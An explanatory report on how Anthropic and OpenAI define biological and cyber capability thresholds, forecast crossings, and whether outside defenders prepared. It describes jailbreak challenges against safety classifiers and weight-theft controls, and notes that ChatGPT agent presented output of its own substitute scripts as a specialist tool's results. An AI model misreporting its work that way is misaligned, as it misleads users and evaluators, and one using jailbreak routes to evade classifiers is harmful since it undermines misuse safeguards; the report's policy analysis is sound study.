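# AI developers' advance warnings of biological and cyber capability, and whether defenders prepared

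## Capability thresholds and what counts as an advance warning

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that an AI developer defines in advance, along with the safeguards it will apply when one of its models reaches that level. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both use such thresholds to decide whether and how to release a model. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. The dangers both companies study include models helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

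Since 2025, both companies have also said publicly that future models would probably reach a dangerous level. Such advance warnings matter to many defenders outside the companies, such as health agencies, firms that sell synthetic DNA, corporate security teams, and the maintainers of widely used software. If a developer announces that its next models may help an amateur make a pathogen, these defenders gain some time to prepare. It is harder to establish whether they use that time, and whether they do so because of the warning, than whether the forecast came true.

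### How the two frameworks work

Both companies follow the same basic order. They test a model during development, compare the results with a written threshold, make an internal decision and apply the safeguards that go with it.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 is stricter about misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that applied when the company first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, staff begin with a quick check of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one they tested in full. A model meets that description if it performs on relevant tests as though it had been trained with at least four times as much compute as the earlier model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting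 have accumulated.

In the full assessment that follows, testers map the ways an attacker might use the model. They test versions without safety training, because an attacker might talk the model out of its refusals (a "jailbreak") or steal it. They also informally forecast how the results will change before the next round. All this goes into a Capability Report for the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision.

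Under this procedure, Anthropic may keep the weaker safeguards only if it can show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Otherwise, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated that there might be a substantial period when it could not rule out the risk, even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

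OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two capability levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development.

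OpenAI starts with automated evaluations and sets a score for each in advance that indicates a model may have reached the threshold. Slower studies can follow, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside specialists to draw out dangerous abilities. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards before anyone has made a formal finding, so it has a reason to forecast capabilities whether or not it publishes the forecasts.

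The two biology thresholds are similar. A model reaches Anthropic's, called CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. A model reaches OpenAI's, called High, if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices, meaning anyone with basic relevant training, to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual assistance, which researchers usually call uplift, is help beyond what the person could have had anyway. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Only Anthropic's wording covers using the weapon as well as creating it.

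Neither definition quantifies "significantly" or "meaningful", and nobody can run the real experiment, so testers rely on proxies such as questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) concedes that the company's assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict misuse. OpenAI also treats its test results as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might reveal more capability. So when a company announces that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, it is reporting its executives' judgement of indirect evidence. Such announcements need careful reading, though relying on judgement does not make them arbitrary.

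The frameworks differed more on cybersecurity. OpenAI's had a High level for cyber capability both before and in the April 2025 version. Anthropic's had no cyber threshold in May 2025 and only listed cyber operations as an ability to keep assessing, partly because the same abilities might help defence.

Both companies have since changed their rules, and Anthropic (2026) describes its February 2026 version as a comprehensive rewrite. The biology threshold barely changed. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that reach it. In a larger change, Anthropic now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone.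 OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document on legal requirements in California and the European Union. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

### Forecasts, precautionary designations and confirmed crossings

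Developers' announcements about dangerous capability fall into three kinds, which press reports and policy debates easily run together.

In the strict sense, an advance warning is a forecast that coming models will probably reach a threshold. OpenAI can make such forecasts because it tests its models while they are still in training. In February 2025, in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety report on a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, the company judged its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected them to cross that line in the near future and encouraged others to prepare, for instance by strengthening physical security around materials that could contribute to such threats. In June it repeated the forecast for "upcoming" models. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of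 safety systems, expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach the level. None of these statements gave a date, so a health official who read them in 2025 would have had to guess when models might reach the threshold.

A developer makes a precautionary designation when it cannot rule out that a particular model has reached a threshold, so it treats the model as if it had. Claude Opus 4 is the standard example. Anthropic released it under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, while stating that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them and that it might remove or adjust them later. The designation is therefore not proof that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic also said that acting early let it test and refine the safeguards before it needed them. A designation at launch comes late for defenders, because anyone who first paid attention that day had no time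 left to prepare before release.

A confirmed crossing means the developer has concluded that a model does meet the threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach it. By then, OpenAI was already telling the maintainers of affected software about flaws that Astra had found.

The Astra case also shows that one model can quickly pass through more than one of these stages. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Confirmation came 25 days later. Because Astra was still unreleased, the August statement was both a precautionary designation and a warning, and OpenAI said it was publishing it to inform the public and the safety and security communities. OpenAI also gave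 some notice privately. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release.

Earlier warnings tend to be less certain. A forecast gives defenders the most time to prepare but leaves the most doubt. If they wait for confirmation that a model has crossed a threshold, they may have firm evidence but only weeks or no time to prepare.

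### Who has to prepare, and how long they have

A few weeks' warning is generally more useful to cyber defenders than to biosecurity defenders. Cyber defenders include security teams inside companies and public bodies, software maintainers and national cybersecurity agencies. A maintainer who learns of a flaw can have a fix ready within days, although every organisation that runs the software still has to install it. Biosecurity defenders include health agencies, governments that stockpile medicines and protective equipment, and DNA suppliers that carry out synthesis screening (checking orders and customers for signs of danger). In its June 2025 forecast, OpenAI called for stronger screening, better early detection of new pathogens and infrastructure hardened against biological threats. These take a long time to build. A legislature has to pass a screening law before any regulator can enforce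 it, and a stockpile needs a budget, a contract and a manufacturer. With a month's notice, a security team might work through its backlog of unpatched systems, while a health ministry would probably get no further than drafting a funding request.

Attackers face some of this disadvantage too. Someone with a cyber tool can use it the same day, while someone with instructions for a pathogen still needs a laboratory and materials, which OpenAI described as a real but not absolute barrier. But cyber defenders can use the dangerous capability themselves, because maintainers can use a model that finds flaws to find them before attackers do. This is the argument for trusted access, in which a developer gives vetted users abilities that it withholds from everyone else. In biology, the capability helps defenders less directly. Anthropic wrote of its CBRN-3 threshold that there was "no clear reason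 to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities".

Lead time begins with a warning, and it can end when a developer releases a model that it treats as having the capability. If the model has strong safeguards, though, the developer can block dangerous answers, monitor use and close accounts. Attackers don't gain the capability from the release while those safeguards work, so defenders may still have time after the launch.

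That remaining time runs out when the capability spreads beyond the developer's control, most likely through an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can retrain it to stop refusing. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 policy that a model with public weights might never pass the tests required by ASL-3, because further training can probably remove its safeguards easily. Once open-weight models match the abilities that Anthropic or OpenAI warned about, those two companies' precautions protect against much less. A rival that releases an equally capable closed model with weak safeguards would have a similar effect.

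Both companies have written this possibility into their rules. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic said it rewrote its rules in 2026 because, if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a problem for biosecurity, because the measures that would still work after open-weight models have caught up take years to put in place. A DNA supplier, for example, can refuse a dangerous order whichever model the customer used.

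### Telling a response from a coincidence

Plenty of biosecurity and cybersecurity work predated all of these warnings, and more would have followed without them. Four questions help distinguish a response to a warning from an action that merely came after it.

1. **Did the action follow the warning?** This rules out more than one might expect. When OpenAI called for better synthesis screening in June 2025, it referred to a recent executive order on the subject, so that order cannot have been a response to the June forecast.
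2. **Did the actor cite the warning?** A budget request or a piece of official guidance that names a developer's forecast is good evidence of influence. It falls short of proof, because officials also cite convenient warnings in support of programmes they already wanted.
3. **Was the action already planned?** If so, the most that the warning can have done is to speed it up or enlarge it. That still counts for something, provided that there is an earlier timetable or budget to compare with.
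4. **Did it go beyond statements?** Open letters and conferences show attention. Preparation means money, binding rules or a change in what people do each day, such as how fast a team installs patches or which orders a DNA supplier turns away.

The second question needs the most caution. A government that heard about a model in private, as the White House did with Astra, may act on what it heard and never mention it, so its silence is weak evidence that the warning had no influence. A surge of defensive work soon after a forecast is also weak evidence that the forecast prompted it, because developers and defenders may both be reacting to the same thing. Security teams can see for themselves that publicly available models are improving and that their own networks are under attack. Those attacks may explain more of the surge than anything a developer published.

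Activity that developers organise should be assessed separately from defenders' own preparations. When OpenAI announced its forecast in June 2025, it also announced a biodefence summit that July for government researchers and non-governmental organisations. The summit shows that OpenAI wanted others to prepare, but evidence that they did would have to come from changes the attendees made afterwards.

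## February to May 2025: Anthropic's forecast and the activation of ASL-3

On 24 February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its baseline ASL-2 protections. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* warned of "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". Eighty-seven days later, on 22 May, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

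Anthropic addressed the February forecast mainly to other AI developers. It expected that most advanced models would soon be similarly hard to assess, and it wanted to share what it had learned. In its own forecast that month, OpenAI had at least encouraged others to secure dangerous materials. A health agency would have had to find Anthropic's forecast in a long technical document and work out for itself how to respond.

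The evidence for the forecast was fairly modest. Anthropic had run two small trials in which people spent 12 hours over two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model and some without. Outside participants averaged 24% without it and 50% with it, and Anthropic staff averaged 27% and 57%, an uplift of about 2.1 times in both groups. Both groups fell well short of the 80% average among assisted participants that Anthropic had decided beforehand would indicate ASL-3 capability, although one employee scored 91%. Every plan still contained critical mistakes. The model also scored 69.7% on a separate 13-part virology test, and Anthropic could neither rule out nor confirm the capability from that result.

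### The tests on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic distinguishes between "rule-out" tests, which a model must do badly on to be cleared, and "rule-in" tests, which could establish that it has crossed a threshold. Rule-in tests are harder to run and usually need human participants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explains that the company concentrated on ruling capabilities out for the Claude 4 models. Opus 4 did too well on the rule-out tests to be cleared, but those tests could not establish that it had crossed the threshold.

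The most direct evidence came from a new version of the planning trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic prefers such trials to quizzes because they compare a model with the internet, which people already have. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

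| Test | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, average score (control group 25%) | 42% | 63% | See uplift |
| Planning trial, uplift | 1.70 times | 2.53 times | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 |
| First virology task, best of five attempts | 55% | 83% | Rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% |
| Second virology task, success within five attempts | 63.5% | 72% | Rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% |
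| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Concern from 27 |

Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, the highest level that Anthropic considered acceptable. Anthropic still declined to clear the model because the result was close to that limit, and the trial was too small to measure such a small difference reliably. The company reported margins of 13 percentage points on the average scores of both the control group and the Opus 4 group. At their extremes, these margins would put the uplift, which is the ratio of the two averages, anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. Grading also affected the measured uplift. When Deloitte updated its rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift fell from about 2.1 to 1.53, a bigger change than the gap between Opus 4's uplift and the 2.8 limit.

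A written plan is also weak evidence that someone could make a weapon, because it leaves out laboratory skill, materials and persistence. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it kept similar limits for the written trial to be conservative. All participants, including those who used Opus 4, again made critical errors.

The virology tasks tested whether a model could use tools to complete long design and planning work without a human partner. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above Anthropic's rule-in threshold. Anthropic said the result increased its concern but did not treat it as conclusive. That seems reasonable for a best-of-five score on one task, though it also means the threshold did not work as a trigger.

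Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process but made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Opus 4 did no better than earlier models on the knowledge questions, but Anthropic considered the human grading of those questions unreliable. Multiple-choice tests had also become less useful. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most of the publicly described ones.

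Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under ASL-2. Its uplift was well below the 2.8 threshold, and Deloitte's specialists rated it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. But both its virology scores fell in the middle range, where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation, and the planning trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of the model. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect the results to change its decision. Keeping Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 therefore also required judgement, though less than the decision on Opus 4.

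### Why Anthropic acted before it knew

Anthropic had made its main decision before these results came in. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to put the stricter protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not determined that the model needed them. Acting early gave it time to refine the protections, and it noted that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold. Waiting for a firm answer could have meant delaying the release or selling the model with weaker safeguards in the meantime.

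In February, Anthropic predicted that its next model might need ASL-3, and it then decided to apply ASL-3 to that model whether or not the model needed it. The May activation is therefore good evidence that Anthropic took its forecast seriously, but much weaker evidence that the forecast was correct.

### What the safeguards were for

Anthropic assumed that a novice trying to misuse the model would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it set out to prevent sustained help rather than the release of single facts. To get such help, an attacker would probably need a "universal jailbreak", one that works on almost any question in a field.

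The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower and more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards to find jailbreaks that got through. Anthropic also offered up to $26,000 to anyone who reported a universal jailbreak, and paid contractors to watch public forums and black markets for such jailbreaks. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions from the classifiers. Anthropic vetted applicants by hand and kept monitoring their use, an early form of trusted access. Everyone else could still use Opus 4 for other purposes, whereas a year later Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

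A public challenge provided some evidence that the classifiers worked. It used earlier versions, trained on questions about chemical weapons. The defences failed to stop 339 people on the first of eight questions, but only four people got through all eight, and each of them needed at least 33 hours. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) cautioned that the deployed classifiers might be easier to defeat because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests. Testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had remedies.

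The policy required a model to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean placing significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, and argued that the drawbacks of trying to block every route would outweigh the benefits. It accepted that protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little help or who took an approach Anthropic had not focused on.

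To prevent theft of the model's weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve any access to the weights, and approval expires automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are so large that a low enough limit would give security staff time to notice a theft in progress. Anthropic called these limits preliminary. It designed the controls to protect against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not against determined attacks by states.

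Anthropic said the classifiers required moderate extra computing power and expected them to block some legitimate requests. Security and related work took up 5.2% of its staff.

### When precaution is worth the cost

Anthropic did not publish a calculation to justify applying stricter safeguards to a model that might not need them, but a simple one with illustrative figures shows what the argument depends on. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and that a year of stricter safeguards costs $20 million. Suppose also that, if the model has crossed the threshold, releasing it without the safeguards adds a one-in-1,000 chance that someone uses it that year in an attack causing $500 billion in damage, and that the safeguards would prevent half of such attacks.

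- **Without the safeguards**, the expected damage is 0.2 × 0.001 × $500 billion, or $100 million.
- **With them**, the expected damage falls to $50 million, and adding the $20 million cost gives $70 million.

The safeguards are worth having despite an 80% chance that they prove needless, because they pay for themselves whenever the chance of a crossing is above 8%. But if the added chance of an attack is one in 10,000, the expected damage without safeguards is only $10 million, while the total with them is $25 million. Nobody knows which figure for the added chance is closer to the truth. Anthropic wrote that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics".

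The stronger argument for precaution is probably that Anthropic could switch off safeguards that proved unnecessary but could not reverse a pandemic. Most of the damage from a pandemic would also fall on people outside the company, so a developer that considered only its own losses would adopt too few safeguards.

### What outsiders could learn from the announcement

The same caution makes a designation less informative to everyone else. If 20 of 100 models have crossed a threshold, again using illustrative numbers, any given model has a 20% chance of having crossed. If developers flag all 20 and half of the other 80, a flagged model's chance is 20 in 60, or about 33%. If they flag all 20 and only a tenth of the other 80, it is 20 in 28, or about 71%. If they flag every model, outsiders learn nothing from the flags.

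In this example, clearing a model is more informative than flagging one, because none of the cleared models has crossed the threshold. In practice, that holds only if the tests never miss a model that has crossed it.

A one in three chance could still justify action by a health agency, given the stakes, but it is less likely to persuade a finance ministry. Anthropic reached a similar view in February 2026, when it wrote that its uncertainty about whether models had crossed a capability threshold made for "a weak external case for taking multilateral action" across the industry.

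Biosecurity bodies also needed to know what to prepare for. They could learn from Anthropic's documents that it was most concerned about pandemics, that it had in mind attackers with only basic technical training, and that a model could considerably improve such people's written plans. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME more explicitly that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

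Anthropic did not publish which threats it had prioritised or which steps had become easier, and it kept some thresholds and results private. It gave its complete assessment to its outside red-teamers and pre-deployment evaluators. The company said it withheld details of the threats to avoid making attempts at misuse more likely. This is a serious reason, since a precise public list of what a model makes easier would help attackers choose a project. Anthropic's warning gave hospitals and health ministries another reason to support general measures, such as better detection and larger stocks of protective equipment, but without the details they could not tell which of these had become more urgent.

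DNA suppliers got more specific information. Anthropic had used an evaluation from the non-profit SecureBio to test whether models could design DNA orders for ten pathogens that would get past synthesis screening and still produce a working result. The models could do one or the other, but none could do both. A supplier could reasonably conclude that screening remained a real obstacle, and that it should start testing its software against orders designed with AI. However, these results were about 100 pages into a report that also covered coding, blackmail and the model's welfare.

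### The charge that Anthropic had loosened its commitments

Outsiders who could not see the evidence had to rely on Anthropic's word. On the day of the launch, the journalist Garrison Lovely questioned in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) whether the company had kept a promise from its original 2023 policy. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3, and to include "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show when a model was approaching ASL-4. It had now released a model under ASL-3 without publishing those evaluations.

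An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. This is true, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 against the biological threshold before ruling out ASL-4. Lovely replied that the thresholds were less specific than what Anthropic had promised. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, since the board must approve revisions in consultation with a trust set up to hold Anthropic to account.

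The timing gives the criticism some force. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company decided in its update of 31 March 2025 to drop its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It did so five weeks after forecasting that its next model might need ASL-3, just as the commitment was about to apply. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for the change, which was that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, so it made more sense to review all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

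On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new one excluded all insiders working for a state, and any employee who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few employees. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a single thief could post the weights online and give everyone an unguarded copy.

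Neither change shows that Opus 4 was unsafe to release, and Anthropic had put substantial protections in place without any law requiring them. But the changes matter to defenders who were counting on those protections to give them extra time, because the company that set the standard could also revise it shortly before having to meet it.

### What became of the designation

Anthropic had said that it might return Opus 4 to the weaker protections if further testing cleared it, but the precaution became permanent. In August 2025, the company released an updated model, Claude Opus 4.1, which it judged was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4. Anthropic's policy therefore did not require new threshold tests, according to its *System Card Addendum* (2025).

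By February 2026, Anthropic still could not say whether its models had definitely crossed the threshold, and it described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". The models now passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, one of several studies of novices around this time, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models had also come out by the time such studies finished. Developers were losing the ability to show that a model was below the threshold, which was the most informative thing they could tell outsiders.

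When Anthropic rewrote its policy that month, it kept ASL-3, which by then it considered practical, as a minimum. However, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer listed controls for future levels and said that developers should instead make a strong argument that their models are safe. More importantly, Anthropic dropped the original policy's commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version requires delays only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors in building a highly capable model.

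Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though people could easily have got the impression that it was binding itself. His description of the earlier documents is fair, and it also supports Lovely's point about how little a voluntary commitment guarantees. Anthropic kept to the level of protection it could maintain alone, and gave up the unconditional promise before it reached levels where keeping it might have meant stopping.

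The 2026 policy offers outside defenders guidance that they did not get in 2025. If a model can help a well-resourced team create new kinds of biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to harm, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share these with policymakers. The policy includes no such plan for the lower threshold that led Anthropic to activate ASL-3 for Opus 4.

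## February to August 2025: OpenAI's forecast of High biological capability

OpenAI published its first biology warning on 25 February 2025, the day after Anthropic's forecast. In its safety report on deep research, it judged that its models were "on the cusp" of High biological capability. On 18 June, the company forecast that upcoming models would reach that level. It released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, on 17 July, and GPT-5 in August.

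OpenAI published the February warning 142 days before it released ChatGPT agent, and the June forecast 29 days before. The February warning was easier to miss because it was on the seventeenth page of a technical report, which OpenAI published weeks after releasing the product it described, as Fortune (2025) noted. The June forecast had its own blog post and drew press coverage, but it left defenders too little time for anything that needed a new budget or law.

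The test results behind the February warning were mixed. OpenAI rated deep research Medium under the version of its framework then in force, because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. With web access and without safety training, it correctly answered 62% of 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, against a human average of 40%. It was weaker at repairing faulty laboratory protocols, where the released version scored 28%, against a median of 42% among 19 scientists with PhDs. Outside experts who saw the results and briefly used the model thought it would not fully enable the average novice. OpenAI's forecast therefore depended heavily on its expectation that capabilities would keep rising quickly.

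### What the June post asked of others

In June, OpenAI called for better screening, detection and infrastructure, and for investment in biosecurity innovation. It did not repeat its February suggestion to physically secure dangerous materials.

These requests were not very specific. OpenAI gave no dates for the models or the defences, and it addressed the "public and private sectors" without naming an agency, industry body or type of company. Only the request on screening referred to an existing policy. A DNA supplier could not tell from the post whether to check its customers more carefully, test its software against AI-designed orders or wait for a regulator. OpenAI described its own safeguards in much more detail, including training models to refuse dangerous requests and suspending accounts.

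Some of these omissions have reasonable excuses. An AI company has no authority to set a health ministry's priorities, and OpenAI said it was withholding details that could help people get around its safeguards. The missing date is harder to excuse, because OpenAI could have said that the first such model might arrive that summer. It released ChatGPT agent within a month of the post, so it was probably already testing the product when it published the post.

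Defenders could still learn something about what to prepare for. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said the company was more worried about people replicating threats that experts already understood than about entirely new ones. That would make existing vaccines, diagnostic tests and lists of controlled pathogens more relevant. OpenAI also cautioned in the post, arguably most importantly for governments, that other organisations might not take the same precautions and that biological capabilities might soon be widely accessible.

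### The tests behind the ChatGPT agent decision

ChatGPT agent combined deep research's ability to search and summarise with tools for operating a web browser and running code. For most of its biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse requests. The results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) appear to show only a small improvement.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
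|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | No better than earlier OpenAI models | Average human score: 40% |
| Repairing faulty lab protocols, 108 questions | Best of the models tested, but below 42% | Median PhD scientist: 42% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | Between 63% and 80% | 80th-percentile PhD expert: 63%; expert consensus: 80% |
| SecureBio questions that depend on literature searches, 10 questions | 4 correct | OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5 |

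SecureBio's outside evaluation gave the clearest evidence of a change. Eight of its staff found that the agent outperformed o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, and roughly matched it on other tasks. SecureBio thought this improvement gave the agent some qualitatively new abilities that would be useful to a malicious user. The agent partly completed a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen, getting past an error that had hindered earlier models. However, it could not run a specialist biological design tool, and it presented the output of its own substitute scripts as the tool's results.

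SecureBio chose the ten literature questions partly because o3 usually got them wrong, so the results show where the agent had improved but do not measure how much better it was overall. The agent did no better than o3 on 15 hard virology questions that o3 also tended to fail. During two further tests, the product's behaviour seemed to change, and it began to answer after a single short step of reasoning. It then scored below o3, but those scores may understate what it could do.

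OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use the helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and researchers from other fields, especially those with laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. These findings suggest uplift for people somewhat more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's definition of High, although the experts also worried about a persistent novice with resources.

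The only trial with novices tested the safeguards. OpenAI recruited contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology and gave them two one-hour quizzes, one on the toxin abrin and one on anthrax. Each person took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources, and the other with those resources plus ChatGPT agent.

- **Abrin:** the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it.
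- **Anthrax:** the average score was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it.

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and found no sign that the agent's effect exceeded that (p = 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax). The published margins of error imply a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation for abrin and none for anthrax. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect, but it was too small to rule out a modest one.

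The participants used a version of the product with its safeguards on, so their scores could have stayed low because the model lacked the knowledge or because the safeguards blocked its answers. Anthropic's planning trial on Claude Opus 4 measured capability more directly because Anthropic had removed the safeguards. OpenAI's High threshold is about whether a model helps novices, but the company reported no equivalent trial for ChatGPT agent, so it had no direct measurement of whether the unrestricted model did.

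### Designating without definitive evidence

OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it decided that indirect evidence from a series of small gains could be enough.

OpenAI argued that each recent improvement might look minor on its own, but that together they could carry a model over the threshold. Suppose a test can reliably detect a gain of ten points, and each of four successive models improves by four. No model would look clearly better than the one before it, yet the last would be 16 points ahead of where the series began. A developer that waited for an obvious jump could fail to notice that its models had crossed the threshold. OpenAI considered its earlier models to be on the verge of crossing it already, so even a small gain was a reason to act.

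This argument does not show where High capability begins. OpenAI had placed o3 below High, and ChatGPT agent matched o3 on many of the same tests. OpenAI compared the agent with human experts but did not say what combination of results would have counted as High. The agent's better research abilities are a plausible reason for treating it differently, but another company could have used the same results to set the threshold one model earlier or later.

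The decision to designate GPT-5 as High was even more clearly a matter of policy. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence and wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of High. It treated GPT-5 as High mainly to prepare for later updates that might be more capable. SecureBio found the model broadly similar to o3. On SecureBio's virology test, for example, GPT-5 scored 41.4% and o3 42.0%, while human experts averaged 22.6% on questions tailored to their specialities.

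OpenAI had used the same phrase, "on the cusp", in February. Six months and two designations later, its description of the evidence had barely changed. The July and August releases therefore show that OpenAI was willing to accept the burdens of acting on its June forecast, but they do not establish that the forecast was right.

Some OpenAI staff described the risk more confidently than the company's official documents did. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quoted the researcher Boaz Barak as saying that "the risk is very real", and that it was no longer true that models only provided information people could find by searching. Barak acknowledged that OpenAI could not be sure the agent would help novices, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without such safeguards. Nolan's article said the High classification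 meant that the model can meaningfully help novices, although OpenAI had applied it as a precaution. A health official who relied on the press would have read a firmer claim than OpenAI had made.

### The safeguard claims and their critics

Once OpenAI treated a model as High, it had to justify the release by arguing that the safeguards worked, because it could no longer argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous. For ChatGPT agent, it claimed that with those safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model".

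The safeguards resembled Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checked those for dangerous content and could block it. OpenAI also banned users who sought such content and said it might report extreme cases to the police.

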